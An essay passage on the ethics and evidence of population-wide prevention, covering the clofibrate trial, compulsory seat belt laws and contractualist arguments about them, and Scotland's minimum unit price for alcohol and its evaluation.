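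Oliver and colleagues were unsure how to interpret the deaths. After adjustment for their younger age, the men with low cholesterol had died of causes other than heart disease almost as often as the men on clofibrate, so the high-cholesterol controls may have had unusually few such deaths by chance. This is a fair reason to doubt the size of the effect, but only the two high-cholesterol groups were randomised, and these deaths were more common in the group given clofibrate. The report recommended against using clofibrate for prevention across the community.

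Longer follow-up made the results look worse at first, then somewhat better. *W.H.O. cooperative trial on primary prevention of ischaemic heart disease using clofibrate* (1980) put the excess mortality in the clofibrate group at 25% after an average of 9.6 years. No single disease explained the excess, and it was unrelated to how long a man had taken the drug or how far his cholesterol had fallen. The investigators considered a lasting toxic effect, some harm from removing cholesterol from the body and, "remotely", chance. *WHO cooperative trial on primary prevention of ischaemic heart disease* (Oliver, Heady and colleagues, 1984) gave the final count after 13.2 years, when the excess over the whole period was down to 11%. The clofibrate group had nine fewer of the newly reported deaths. Rose's wording, that the drug "seems to have killed more than it saved", is about as strong as the evidence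 allows.

The harm was hard to detect even for the people monitoring the trial. To protect the trial from bias, only the statisticians and one epidemiologist saw the results as they came in. By the end of 1972 the trend in deaths was bad enough for them to inform the investigators. The trend improved in 1973 but was worsening again by the end of 1974. The investigators considered stopping in 1975 but decided to examine the cancer deaths first, and what they found reassured them. The excess in deaths neared the usual threshold of statistical significance late in 1976, but the trial was already closing by then.

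The trial also supports Rose's view that people at high risk get the best balance of benefit and harm. Oliver and colleagues divided the men into quarters by their risk at entry. In the highest-risk quarter, treated men had 3.7 fewer heart attacks per 1,000 a year than untreated men. In the lowest quarter they had 1.4 fewer, and in the next quarter up only 0.5. If fatal complications were equally common in all four quarters, at about 1 per 1,000, the men at lower risk gained little from the drug to offset that harm.

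### Removing a hazard and adding a remedy

The clofibrate trial prompted Rose's rule that removing an abnormal exposure can be presumed safe, but adding something protective needs evidence. He counted moderating recent changes in diet as removing an exposure, and jogging as adding protection.

The second part of the rule demands evidence but does not forbid anything. Vaccines and statins meet this demand because researchers have tested them in large trials. Heath's *Combating Disease Mongering* gives a further reason for it. A doctor treating a sick patient can see whether the treatment is working and stop it if it isn't. But someone who takes a preventive drug and stays well might have stayed well anyway, so the doctor never sees a reason to stop it.

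The first part is weaker than it sounds, because people who give something up usually replace it. In a trial among American veterans, which Oliver and colleagues discuss, the investigators replaced much of the animal fat in the men's diet with polyunsaturated fat. Rose might have called that moderating a dietary deviation. But 31 men on the new diet died of cancer, compared with 17 on the ordinary one. Later analysis of this and similar trials found no significant excess of cancer, so the alarm was probably false, but only further study could settle it. Salt raises the same difficulty. Bread can be made with less salt and nothing in its place, but if potassium chloride replaces some of the salt, the added potassium needs its own evidence.

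The presumption also depends on what counts as normal. Lower salt intake and cleaner air return people to conditions that humans lived in for most of their history, which is a reason to expect no unpleasant surprises. The presumption is weaker the further a measure departs from any condition people have lived in.

The reason for demanding proof is clearest when many people take a drug. Suppose 50 million people take a preventive drug that kills 1 in 1,000 of them each year. Each person has a 99.9% chance of surviving the drug in any year, but it kills 50,000 people a year, or about a quarter of a million in five years. This is Rose's paradox in reverse, because a small risk to each person adds up to a large harm to the population.

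Doctors would be unlikely to notice the extra deaths caused by clofibrate. If a doctor had 2,000 patients like the men in the clofibrate trial, about eight would die in a year without the drug and about ten with it. One of the two extra deaths might be from cancer and the other from a gall bladder operation, and neither would look like an effect of the drug.

A large enough trial can detect a small increase in deaths from a drug. With a background death rate like that in the clofibrate trial, investigators would need to follow about 18,000 people in each group for five years to have a 90% chance of detecting one extra death per 1,000 people a year. That is more than three times as many people per group as the clofibrate trial had. A drug that killed only 1 in 10,000 people a year would still cause 5,000 deaths a year among 50 million users, and a trial would need about 1.6 million people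 in each group to detect the effect.

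## Compulsory seat belts: may everyone be burdened to save a few?

A seat belt is much safer than clofibrate, but it does almost as little for the typical person who uses it. Rose used seat belts as one of his examples of the prevention paradox. He estimated in 1981 that if about 400 people wore a belt all their lives, it would save one of them and make no difference to whether the others lived or died.

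Someone who makes two car journeys a day for 60 years fastens a belt about 44,000 times, so on Rose's estimate it takes some 17.5 million fastenings to save a life. American figures give a similar result. Kelleher (2013), in *Prevention, Rescue, and Tiny Risks*, puts the risk of dying on an average car trip at about 1 in 10 million, and a belt that halved it would save one life in 20 million trips. Kelleher says people reasonably accept that sort of risk to go out and buy a cupcake.

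### What the laws did to deaths

The Australian state of Victoria passed the first compulsory seat belt law in 1970. New York became the first American state to do so in 1984, and New Hampshire is now the only state without one.

According to US Department of Transportation figures reported in *Motor Vehicle Safety*, wearing a seat belt cuts the risk of death in a car by 45%. A law has a smaller effect on total deaths, because it helps only people who would not otherwise have worn a belt. If a law raises belt use from 50% to 70%, and each new wearer's risk falls by 45%, deaths should fall by about 12%.

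Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, measured the actual fall in deaths by comparing American states from 1983 to 2019. Where police could stop a driver merely for not wearing a belt, the law reduced deaths among people in vehicles by 5 to 9%. Laws that let police issue a fine only if they had stopped the driver for something else had weaker effects, which disappeared under some statistical methods.

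Carpenter and Stehr found that seat belt laws had the largest effect on the American teenagers most likely to crash, such as drinkers, and cut deaths among young people by 8%, according to the abstract quoted in Healthcare Economist's *Mandatory seat belt laws* (2008). For this group, the finding contradicts one possible explanation for the laws' modest results, which is that careful drivers obey them and reckless drivers ignore them.

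A more serious objection is that belts make people drive worse. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that drivers who feel safer take more risks, and the British geographer John Adams made the same case against Britain's proposed law. In July 1981, just before Parliament voted, the Royal Society for the Prevention of Accidents wrote to every member to say that Adams's thesis "remains unproven". Adams published the letter in *Seat belts* (2009).

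Deaths among pedestrians and cyclists are a good test of the theory that seat belts make drivers less careful, because these people face any extra danger from bad driving and get no protection from the driver's belt. Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, found no significant support for the theory. Anderson and colleagues, with 22 more years of data, mostly found none either. But when they gave populous states more weight, moving from a weak law to a strong one was associated with more deaths outside the vehicle in three of four versions of the analysis. So belt laws save lives among drivers and passengers, but they may shift some danger onto other people.

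Adams had a stronger case that officials exaggerated the law's benefits. In 2008 the British government announced that the law had saved 60,000 lives in 25 years, or 2,400 a year. Adams (2008) called this a myth in *Myth Inflation*. Road deaths in Great Britain fell by only about 500 in 1983, the law's first year, when new breath tests for drink-driving also came in. Traffic grew a great deal afterwards, so the yearly saving could have grown too, but it is very unlikely to have averaged nearly five times the entire first-year fall. In America, Cohen and Einav also found a significantly smaller benefit than the government's road safety agency had assumed.

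### Adding up the burdens, or justifying them to each person

Suppose that fastening a belt takes five seconds. Someone who makes two journeys a day for 60 years then spends about two and a half days doing it. Rose's 400 people together spend 2.8 years, and one of them gains perhaps 40 years of life. On an aggregative view, of which utilitarianism is the best known, the better option is the one with the greater total benefit after everybody's losses are subtracted from everybody's gains, and here that is easily the belt.

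Many philosophers distrust this method because it allows enough trivial burdens to outweigh any harm, however severe. The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon imagined a choice between sparing one person electric shocks and letting millions watch a sports broadcast without interruption. Under this method, the combined pleasure of enough viewers would outweigh that person's pain.

Scanlon's alternative is contractualism, which holds that an act is right if a principle that nobody could reasonably reject would allow it. Each person may object only on their own behalf, so the viewers cannot pool their complaints. The strongest individual complaints against each option are compared, and the victim's is far stronger than any viewer's.

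Contractualism has difficulty justifying saving the larger number of people, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. Suppose a lifeguard can reach only one of two rocks, one with a single stranded swimmer and the other with five. All six have the same complaint about being left to drown, so a strict contractualist might have to toss a coin. One reply is that the lone swimmer's claim cancels one of the five, and the remaining four claims then favor saving the larger group.

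Seat belts raise a further difficulty because nobody knows in advance whom they will save. Contractualists disagree about whether to judge a person's complaint by how things turn out (*ex post*) or by that person's prospects beforehand (*ex ante*). Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, illustrates the disagreement with an example by Johann Frick, the main defender of the *ex ante* view.

In one thought experiment, a virus will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine saves them all but leaves each with a paralysed leg. Another gives each child a 99.9% chance of escaping unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying, so about 1,000 will die. If we compare only how children end up, a child who dies has a stronger complaint than one with a paralysed leg, so we must use the first vaccine. Frick thinks this is wrong. If a healthy life scores 10, life with a paralysed leg 8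 and death 0, the risky vaccine is worth 9.99 to each child and the other is worth 8. Anyone concerned for a single child would therefore choose the risky one. The same reasoning applies to every other child, so the choice can be justified to all of them.

Frick's answer changes if doctors know which 1,000 children the vaccine will fail. Those children would face certain death, and their complaint rules the vaccine out. Scanlon originally judged by outcomes but later changed his position and credited Frick's argument.

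Rüger objects that Frick's view makes too much depend on ignorance. A villain holds 26 hostages in glass boxes. He will either shoot one hostage, Zeta, whose box is too weak to stop a bullet, or fire at the other 25, whose stronger boxes will deflect the bullets but shower them with splinters, lowering the value of each of their lives from 10 to 9.5. Any contractualist who can see Zeta will save her. But suppose the boxes are painted black, so that nobody knows who is in the weak one. Each hostage's prospects are then worth about 9.62 if the villain fires at the weak box and 9.52 if he fires at the others. Frick's view now recommends letting him kill the person in the weak box, although only the paint has changed. Adding up the losses, 12.5 against 10, gives the same answer, so Rüger concludes that judging beforehand reintroduces aggregation.

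This objection is strong, but judging by outcomes has problems that are harder to accept. Almost any ordinary activity, including driving, will eventually kill somebody. In *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, Fried (2015) argues that many proposed alternatives to aggregation are aggregation under another name, and that the rest would forbid all action if applied to everyday risks. In *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, Suikkanen tries to combine the two approaches by counting both the harms that happen and the risks people face.

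The two approaches differ mainly over people whom seat belts injure. *Mandatory vaccination and the 'seat belt analogy' argument* mentions skin abrasions and, more seriously, a perforated bowel. Someone who judges the law by what could be expected beforehand can tell an injured driver that wearing the belt was in the driver's own interest. That may justify the law, but *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that this reasoning cannot explain why the victims of an acceptable risk are owed any compensation.

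### Is it really a paradox?

Stephen John, a philosopher at Cambridge, heard an epidemiologist give a talk in favour of Rose's population strategies. Afterwards the speaker complained that police had fined a friend for driving "just over 80" on the motorway when they could have been chasing boy-racers. John tells the story in *Revisiting the paradox of preventive medicine* because the reasoning in the talk already answered the complaint. Many drivers going slightly too fast may cause more deaths than a few going very fast.

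John thinks the prevention paradox is a real paradox, in the sense that two sound moral principles conflict. In his view, people have good reason to help those in most danger and good reason to save as many people as possible, and Rose's work shows that they cannot always do both. In *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"* (2014), he argues that judging each person's prospects beforehand explains many of our intuitions about such cases, though perhaps not all.

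Thompson (2016), in *Rose's Prevention Paradox*, is more sceptical, and says that the prevention paradox is "not obviously a paradox" as philosophers use the word. He argues that what matters is that the burdens and benefits fall on the same people. Everyone who has to wear a belt also gets its protection, so the question resembles a person's decision about whether a precaution is worth the bother. If it isn't, a government can be justified in not adopting the measure, even though it would have saved lives.

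John and Thompson are partly answering different questions. John's conflict arises when money or police time can go either to a few people in great danger or to many in slight danger. Thompson's description applies when the only choice is whether to burden everyone for their own benefit, and it seems to fit seat belts better. But it depends on counting an improved chance of survival as a benefit, even for the 399 people in 400 whom the belt never saves.

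### Lives with names and lives without

John's conflict is sharpest when one of the people in danger is already in the hospital. Philosophers call such a person an identified life, and they use the term "statistical lives" for the unknown people whom prevention would save. Many people feel that a named patient should come first, even when prevention would save more lives for the same money.

The British ethicist Tony Hope devised a case against this feeling, which Kelleher discusses. A miner is trapped, and the risk to each rescuer falls as the rescue party grows:

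| Rescuers | Risk of death for each | Expected deaths among rescuers |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 0.5 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 2 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 10 |

Each volunteer would prefer to join the largest party, which would lose ten people to save one. Hope thinks a health service makes the same mistake when it neglects prevention to pay for costlier rescues. Kelleher points out that Hope's rescuers take on a new danger, while patients who go without a preventive drug keep the risk they already had.

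Norman Daniels, an American philosopher, defends a limited priority for the identified patient. In one example, Alice will die unless she gets five tablets, while five other people each face a 1 in 5 chance of dying, which one tablet each would eliminate. Either choice saves one life on average, and Daniels would save Alice because the danger is concentrated on her. He would give the tablets to the others if that would save several statistical lives instead of one. Dan Brock and Daniel Wikler reply that whoever dies later will be just as badly off then as Alice is now.

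Kelleher accepts that Alice has the strongest individual claim but denies that this settles the matter. He imagines two automatic firing squads, with time to stop only one. One is aimed at a single prisoner, and the other will shoot one of 1,000 prisoners, picked at random. Kelleher sees no reason to stop one rather than the other. Despite their differences, all these philosophers would choose prevention when it saves more lives than rescue for the same money.

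### How much depends on the size of the burden

This does not mean that people must accept every measure that saves one life in 400. A 1 in 400 chance of gaining 40 years is worth about 37 days to each person. That is far more than the two and a half days spent fastening a belt, but other measures are more burdensome.

The table assumes that each measure lasts 60 years and that a person it saves gains 40 years of life. A burden of 1% means a person would give up 1% of each year to be rid of the measure. Except for the belt's ten seconds a day, the burdens are guesses, and people will disagree about them.

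| Measure | Assumed burden | Total over 60 years | Worth it to each person if it saves at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seat belt | 0.012% | 2.5 days | 1 in 5,800 |
| Daily pill, barely noticed | 0.1% | 22 days | 1 in 670 |
| Daily pill, disliked | 0.5% | 110 days | 1 in 130 |
| Constant monitoring | 2% | 1.2 years | 1 in 33 |

At Rose's rate of 1 in 400, seat belts easily pass the test, while constant monitoring fails by a wide margin. The pill passes for people who hardly notice taking it but fails for those who dislike it, which is a reason to offer it rather than require it.

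When everybody has the same burden and the same chance of benefit, adding up everyone's gains and losses leads to the same conclusion as judging each person's prospects separately. The two methods can lead to different conclusions when burdens are uneven. Suppose that monitoring saves 1 person in 20, so that each person can expect to gain two years. If nine people in ten don't mind it and the tenth minds it so much that it spoils 20% of every year, the average burden is 1.2 years. This is less than the average gain, so the total favours monitoring. But the person who hates it loses the equivalent of 12 years to gain two, and can reasonably object.

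Judging by outcomes leads to the stranger result that 50 million people may be monitored to save just one of them. Each person's expected gain would be worth 25 seconds, against a burden of 1.2 years. But the person who would otherwise die loses 40 years, more than anyone loses by being watched, so an outcome-based contractualist would have to approve. A view designed to protect individuals from being outvoted can therefore justify heavy burdens on everyone for the sake of one.

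### Protecting people from themselves and from others

A seat belt mainly protects the person wearing it, so a law requiring one is paternalistic because it limits people's freedom for their own good. John Stuart Mill objected to paternalism, arguing that the state may use force against adults only to prevent harm to others. *Paternalism in Historical Context* (Weston, 2023) traces how the British Parliament argued about this for a decade.

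In 1962 Parliament gave the government power to make motorcycle helmets compulsory, and only two members of the House of Commons objected. Few members rode motorcycles, and speakers described motorcyclists as reckless youngsters. Seat belts affected much of the population, including the members themselves. Front belts had been required in British cars since 1965, but by the early 1970s only 30% of drivers wore them, despite heavy advertising. Parliament considered ten attempts at a seat belt law between 1973 and 1981 before one passed, and it took effect in 1983. Compelling a minority was much easier than compelling everyone, and population strategies in general have this political disadvantage.

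Supporters often denied that the law was paternalistic. Some argued that people who forgot their belts or misjudged the danger were not really choosing freely. More often they pointed to the burden on other people, such as grieving families, ambulance crews and the health service. By 1979 they put the annual cost at about £100 million. Enoch Powell, who opposed the law, replied that the same reasoning could make any risky activity a crime. His objection has force, because in a country with shared health care almost every private risk burdens somebody else.

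Direct physical harm to others is a better reason. An unbelted passenger in the back can be thrown into the front seat, and *Mandatory vaccination and the ‘seat belt analogy’ argument* cites a fivefold increase in the front occupants' risk of death. But Britain's 1983 law covered only the front seats, so this could not have been its main justification. Other supporters accepted that the law was paternalistic and argued that the large gain justified the small loss of freedom. This is still the usual defence.

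Measures against violence are different because the people who bear the burden are often not the people who benefit. Mill's objection no longer applies, but neither does Thompson's reassurance that everyone is making a trade within their own life. Exemptions are also harder to grant. Sikh motorcyclists who wore turbans won an exemption from the helmet law after three years, and the extra risk fell mostly on them. If a government exempted everyone who objected to being monitored for violence, it might exempt the people it most wanted to monitor.

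### The intervention ladder

The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British advisory body, proposed an "intervention ladder" in 2007 to help governments decide how far to go. It ranks policies by how much they interfere with choice. From the bottom, a government can:

1. do nothing, or simply monitor the situation
2. provide information
3. enable people to choose, for example by offering help to stop smoking
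4. make the healthier option the default
5. offer incentives
6. impose disincentives, such as taxes
7. restrict choice
8. eliminate choice

A government needs a stronger justification for each higher rung of the ladder. British seat belt policy climbed it roughly in order, with belts in every new car and advertising campaigns before wearing them became compulsory. The transport secretary who brought the law into effect disliked it and had looked into every alternative he could find, including audible reminders and airbags.

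The main criticism of the ladder is that it treats freedom from interference as the most important value and assumes that doing nothing needs no defence. Angus Dawson, a public health ethicist, and others have argued that this prejudges the question. Leaving people to die in preventable crashes is also a policy, and a government should have to justify it. Interference also doesn't always leave people less free, because a driver who survives a crash can go on making choices. Jack Ashley, a Labour MP who supported the belt law, told Parliament that "the basic freedom is life". In 2015, Griffiths and West proposed a revised ladder that gives policies credit for increasing people's control over their lives.

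The ladder also ranks policies by the kind of interference, regardless of its size. A belt law belongs near the top although buckling up takes ten seconds a day, while a heavy tax sits lower even if it takes a large part of a poor family's income. Constant monitoring is hard to rank at all, because people under surveillance may still be free to do everything they did before.

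## A minimum price for alcohol in Scotland

Since 1 May 2018, sellers in Scotland have had to charge at least a fixed amount per unit of alcohol, at first 50 pence. A unit is 10 millilitres (8 grams) of pure alcohol. The minimum price applies to everyone, but it costs a few people a great deal and most people very little, whereas a seat belt law puts roughly the same small burden on everyone in a car.

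### How the price floor works

The lowest legal price of a drink depends only on how much alcohol it contains. Multiplying the volume by the strength gives the number of units, and each unit must cost at least 50p.

| Drink | Units | Lowest legal price |
|---|---|---|
| Strong cider, 3 litres at 7.5% | 22.5 | £11.25 |
| Vodka, 70 cl at 37.5% | 26.3 | £13.13 |
| Wine, 75 cl at 12.5% | 9.4 | £4.69 |
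| Beer, four 440 ml cans at 4% | 7.0 | £3.52 |

A shop that had been selling the cider for £4 would have to nearly triple the price, while an £8 bottle of wine could stay at the same price. According to Public Health Scotland's *Evaluating the impact of minimum unit pricing for alcohol in Scotland* (2023), just under half of the alcohol sold in shops in 2017 cost less than 50p a unit. Pubs and restaurants charged £1.08 a unit on average, so the law hardly affected them. In the first year, the price per unit rose by 50% for perry (a pear cider), 26% for cider, 18.5% for supermarkets' own-brand vodka and 6% for wine.

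A tax would be less precise, because a shop can absorb a tax increase and still sell strong cider cheaply. But a tax raises money for the government, whereas sellers keep the extra money from a minimum price.

The heaviest drinkers buy a disproportionate share of the cheapest alcohol. Holmes, Morris and colleagues (2026) estimated what different groups buy under the 50p minimum in *Public health impacts of increasing the minimum unit price for alcohol*. Moderate drinkers, who have up to 14 units a week, make up 71% of Scottish drinkers. They drink about 5 units a week on average and buy 1.3 of them at 50 to 60p. Harmful drinkers, who have more than 35 units a week if they are women and more than 50 if they are men, make up 4%. They average 64 units a week and buy 37 of them at 50 to 60p. Weighted by group size, these estimates imply that harmful drinkers buy about 29% of the cheapest alcohol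 and moderate drinkers about 18%.

A rise in the price of the cheapest alcohol therefore costs a typical harmful drinker nearly 30 times as much as a typical moderate one. The law has much of the effect of a high-risk strategy without anyone having to find the heavy drinkers, test them or persuade them to come to a clinic.

### Who suffers the harm from alcohol

There is an old dispute over whether prevention should concentrate on heavy drinkers at all. In *Alcohol Consumption and the Preventive Paradox*, Kreitman (1986) used two population surveys and a study of groups known for heavy drinking. People who drank more than the recommended "safe limits" had a high risk of harm, but they were only a minority of the people whom alcohol harmed. Kreitman called this the "preventive paradox", though he was describing how most of those harmed came from the low-risk majority, which is not the paradox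 Rose described. He calculated that if everyone kept within the limits, the benefit would be the same as if the whole population cut its drinking to about 70% of the current level. A cut that large would be hard for any government to bring about.

Critics suspected that the pattern came from relying on self-reported problems. Poikolainen, Paljarvi and Mäkelä (2007), in *Alcohol and the preventive paradox*, tested this by linking Finnish surveys to hospital and death records. The 90% of men who drank least accounted for 70% of alcohol-related hospital admissions and 64% of alcohol-related deaths among men. For women, the figures were 60% and 93%.

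These figures are less surprising than they look. Friedmann notes in *Unhealthy Alcohol Use and the Preventive Paradox* that a man needed at least 753 drinks a year, or about two a day, to be in the top tenth, so the "lighter" 90% included men who drank nearly that much. The surveys behind the death figures also dated from 1969 to 1984, while the records ran to 2002, so some of the people who died of drink had probably become heavier drinkers after the survey.

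A more basic criticism is that average intake is a poor guide to the risk of acute harms, such as injuries, fights and alcohol poisoning, which follow a single session of drinking. Chronic harms, such as liver disease, build up over years. Someone who drinks six pints of ordinary beer every Saturday and nothing on other days has about 14 units a week and counts as a moderate drinker, but is drunk every Saturday night. *Unravelling the preventive paradox for acute alcohol problems* reanalyses Kreitman's data along with an Australian survey. The paradox disappears when the amount people drank on the day of the harm is used instead of their average intake.

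In *Drinking patterns and the distribution of alcohol-related harms in Ireland*, O'Dwyer, Mongan and colleagues (2019) show how both sides can be right. They asked 4,338 Irish drinkers about eight harms from their own drinking, including accidents, fights and money problems. They defined a heavy session as at least 60 grams of alcohol, or 7.5 British units.

| Type of drinker | Share of drinkers | Share of harms |
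|---|---|---|
| No heavy sessions in the past year | 31% | 14% |
| Heavy sessions, less than monthly | 31% | 24% |
| Heavy sessions, at least monthly | 32% | 35% |
| Dependent on alcohol | 7% | 27% |

Dependent drinkers had the highest risk but only about a quarter of the harms. Most of the rest occurred among people who were not dependent but sometimes drank a lot at once, rather than among people who only drank lightly, such as a glass of wine with dinner.

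The distribution of chronic harms among drinkers depends on how steeply the risk rises with intake. The table illustrates this with Holmes's three groups, using each group's average intake for everyone in it. The middle group, hazardous drinkers, makes up 25% of drinkers and averages 24.5 units a week.

| If harm rises in proportion to | Moderate drinkers' share | Hazardous drinkers' share | Harmful drinkers' share |
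|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly units | 29% | 50% | 21% |
| The square of weekly units | 5% | 45% | 50% |
| The cube of weekly units | 1% | 26% | 74% |

Most harm occurs outside the heaviest group with the straight line in the first row, but about three quarters of it falls on 4% of drinkers with the steepest curve. Wyper, Mackay and colleagues (2023) report in *Evaluating the impact of alcohol minimum unit pricing on deaths and hospitalisations* that most real curves for alcohol and health are steep and roughly exponential.

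The break-even rule gives different results for the two kinds of harm. Suppose a treatment programme reaches 60% of the high-risk group and prevents half of their harm. On the Irish figures, a programme for dependent drinkers would prevent about 8% of all the mostly acute harms in the survey, so a universal measure that prevented 10% would do better. For a chronic disease that follows the cube curve, the same programme for harmful drinkers would prevent 22% of the harm, and a universal measure would have to prevent more than that to do better, which is much harder.

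### What happened to sales and deaths

Public Health Scotland, the national health agency, led the evaluation and combined 40 publications on the law's effects. It could not randomly assign people to different prices, but it could compare Scotland with England, which had no minimum price.

Sales of alcohol fell by 3% over three years compared with England and Wales. Shop sales of cider fell by 21.5% and spirits by 5.5%, while sales of fortified wine rose by about 14%. One study of household shopping found that alcohol purchases did not change among the 70% of households that bought least, but fell by almost 15% among the 5% that bought most.

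Wyper and colleagues studied deaths from conditions that only alcohol causes, such as alcoholic liver disease. They modelled the trend and seasonal pattern in monthly death rates from January 2012 to April 2018, including a peak every January. They then estimated how much deaths over the next 32 months differed from what the model would have predicted without the law. The model included English death rates so that changes affecting both countries would not be counted as effects of the law. It also allowed for differences in COVID-19 restrictions.

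Deaths were 13.4% lower than expected (uncertainty range 8.3% to 18.4%), or about 156 fewer a year. Hospital admissions were 4.1% lower, but this could have been chance. That estimate also changed with the comparison group, and the reduction disappeared when the comparison was north-west England.

The estimated fall in deaths was much more robust. It stayed between 11.6% and 13.8% when the researchers changed the statistical method, left out the pandemic or compared Scotland with the north of England. They also ran the analysis as if the law had started six months early. If Scottish deaths had already been falling for some other reason, this should have shown a similar fall, but the estimate was only 2.1% and was consistent with no fall at all.

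A 3% fall in sales could prevent 13% of deaths because the heaviest buyers cut back most, and each drink they give up lowers their risk more than it would for a lighter drinker. If the risk of death rises with the square of intake, a 7% cut in heavy drinkers' intake would reduce their deaths by 13.5%.

People in poorer areas benefited most. In each of the four most deprived tenths of Scotland, deaths fell by between 17.5% and 34%. In the other six tenths, the estimated falls were all under 10%, and none was clearly different from zero. Deaths fell by about 15% among men and 12% among women.

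Deaths from chronic causes fell by 14.9%, which accounted for the whole improvement. On the cube curve, a treatment programme would have to reach about 40% of harmful drinkers and halve their deaths to do as well. Deaths from acute causes, such as alcohol poisoning, may have risen. The estimate was a 6.6% increase, but there were so few of these deaths that the true figure could be anything from a 14% fall to a 32% rise. Hospital admissions for acute causes rose by an estimated 10%, which is also very uncertain. Wyper and colleagues suggest that some people ate less to afford alcohol, or switched from cider to spirits, and so got drunk faster.

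This is nearly the opposite of what Kreitman's argument predicts. If the law had worked by making many ordinary drinkers slightly safer, the clearest benefit should have been in acute harms, which are spread widely. Instead, the benefit was in the diseases of the heaviest drinkers. Minimum pricing is good evidence that a rule for everyone can save lives, but it saved them mainly because it affected drinkers so unevenly.

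### Crime and dependent drinkers

The evaluation found no consistent effect on crime. Researchers compared police records in Scotland and Greater Manchester and could not show that the law had increased or reduced it. Emergency department visits did not change noticeably. Of three studies of road accidents, one found an increase, one a decrease and one no difference. The police, health workers and many drinkers had expected more theft and drug use, but this mostly did not happen, although a few small shopkeepers reported more shoplifting.

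The law placed its heaviest burden on people with alcohol dependence and may not have benefited them. *Evaluating the impact of Minimum Unit Pricing in Scotland*, a study of harmful drinkers, found that those with dependence paid much more for alcohol, and found no clear evidence that they drank less. In interviews, some said they had cut back on food, left bills unpaid or borrowed money, though Public Health Scotland found no sign that such experiences were typical.

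Deaths from alcohol dependence syndrome nevertheless fell by 23%. Holmes and colleagues argue that deaths could have fallen so quickly only if people who were already ill drank less. That is plausible, but it assumes that the law caused the fall. The interviews and surveys recruited many participants through treatment services, so they may have missed dependent drinkers who cut down without help. Both findings could be true if some people drank less and survived while others kept drinking and got poorer. An average would not show that uneven burden.

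### Objections to the evidence

The simplest objection is that deaths went up. Scotland had 1,020 alcohol-specific deaths in 2019 and more in every year since. The estimate of 156 lives saved each year comes from comparing actual deaths with a model of what would have happened without the minimum price, so it depends heavily on the choice of comparison. England is a reasonable choice because alcohol deaths in the two countries had followed similar trends since 2012. But Scotland's death rate was about twice as high, and Public Health Scotland could not entirely rule out that differences in alcohol treatment explained the result.

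Others doubt the evaluators' independence. The Scottish Government funds Public Health Scotland, whose staff assessed several studies they had written themselves. Documents the agency released under freedom of information law show that government officials commented on drafts of the final report. The agency also publicly supported keeping the minimum price.

Wyper and colleagues published their analysis plan before doing the study, which made it harder to pick a flattering method afterwards. A team at University College London separately rated the quality of the research, and the finding about the heaviest-buying households came from researchers outside the agency. These are good reasons to trust the main result, although an evaluator with no financial tie to the government would have been better.

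Some of the professionals interviewed for the evaluation objected that shops would profit. The value of shop sales rose, because higher prices more than made up for lower volumes, but nobody could determine the effect on profits. With a tax, the extra money would have gone to the government. Holmes and colleagues explain that Scotland chose a minimum price partly because its government lacked the power to tax alcohol.

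Public support for the law grew between 2013 and 2019, though some in the drinks trade called it excessive interference. By 2019, supporters outnumbered opponents in every age group and at every level of deprivation. Support was weakest in the poorest areas, where the law appears to have saved the most lives.

### The rise to 65p

Inflation weakens a fixed minimum price. To be worth as much as 50p was in 2018, the minimum would have needed to reach 63p by the end of 2024. The government raised it to 65p on 30 September 2024, which was only about 3% more in real terms than the 2018 minimum.

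Holmes and colleagues estimated that a 65p minimum would cut drinking by 12% and prevent 2,578 alcohol-specific deaths over 20 years. But they lacked later data, so they modelled a rise in 2019, with the price then keeping up with inflation. Their 65p would have been about 80p by the end of 2024. They also estimated that letting the minimum fall to 40p would cause about 820 extra deaths over 20 years. This estimate is a closer guide to the actual decision, because an unchanged 50p would have been worth roughly 40p in 2019 prices by the end of 2024. All these estimates depend heavily on how drinkers respond to prices. With an older set of assumptions, the estimated effect of the 65p minimum on drinking was 69% smaller.

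The first full year at 65p was 2025. National Records of Scotland's *Alcohol-specific deaths 2025* (2026) counts 1,152 deaths, down 3% from 2024. Deaths fell by 43 among men and rose by 10 among women. The age-adjusted rate fell from 20.9 to 20.2 per 100,000 people, which could be due to chance. The fall from 22.6 in 2022 is too large to be due to chance, but most of it had happened by 2024, and the higher price applied only to the last three months of that year.

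England had 7,776 alcohol-specific deaths in 2025, 29% more than in 2019, according to the Institute of Alcohol Studies' *Alcohol-specific deaths rise in England in 2025* (2026). Scotland's increase over the same years was 13%. The difference is encouraging, but a raw comparison of two countries does not isolate the effect of the minimum price. The institute, which wants a minimum price in England, quotes its chief executive as saying that Scottish deaths are lower than before the law. Whether that is true depends on the comparison year, since the Scottish rate in 2012 was 18.4.

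### A law with an expiry date

The Scottish Parliament passed the law in 2012, but a legal challenge led by the Scotch Whisky Association delayed its start until 2018. The UK Supreme Court ruled in November 2017 that minimum pricing was a proportionate way to protect health. It accepted that the law would distort the market and hurt some businesses more than others, but considered the intended health benefits more important.

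The court also recognised that the policy was an experiment, and gave weight to two clauses in the law. A review clause required ministers to report to parliament after five years on the policy's effects on health, crime, public safety, public nuisance and children, as well as on producers, sellers and different groups of the public. A sunset clause would end the policy after six years unless parliament voted to keep it, which it did in April 2024.

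Under the sunset clause, minimum pricing would have lapsed if politicians did nothing, whereas an ordinary law stays in force until legislators repeal it, even if it has failed. Supporters therefore had to make their case again with evidence. The review clause made that evidence likely to exist, and its long list of subjects meant that researchers looked for harms as well as benefits. Without that list, there might have been little information about dependent drinkers who went without food.

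Six years is too short to detect every effect of a minimum price. Holmes and colleagues expect a higher minimum price to reduce cancer deaths, but only from about the eleventh year, and a six-year review could miss a slow harm in the same way. An expiry date is also useful only for a measure that a government can really stop. Minimum pricing can be stopped, since shops could lower their prices the next day, and Australia's Northern Territory repealed its own minimum price in March 2025 after a change of government. However, ending a failed policy would not undo the harm it had already done to people.

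The need for fresh decisions also has a drawback. Inflation cut the value of the minimum by about a fifth between 2018 and 2024, without any vote to weaken it. Holmes and colleagues recommend raising it each year in line with inflation and reviewing it perhaps every five years. Ministers could still block an increase, but they would have to do so openly.

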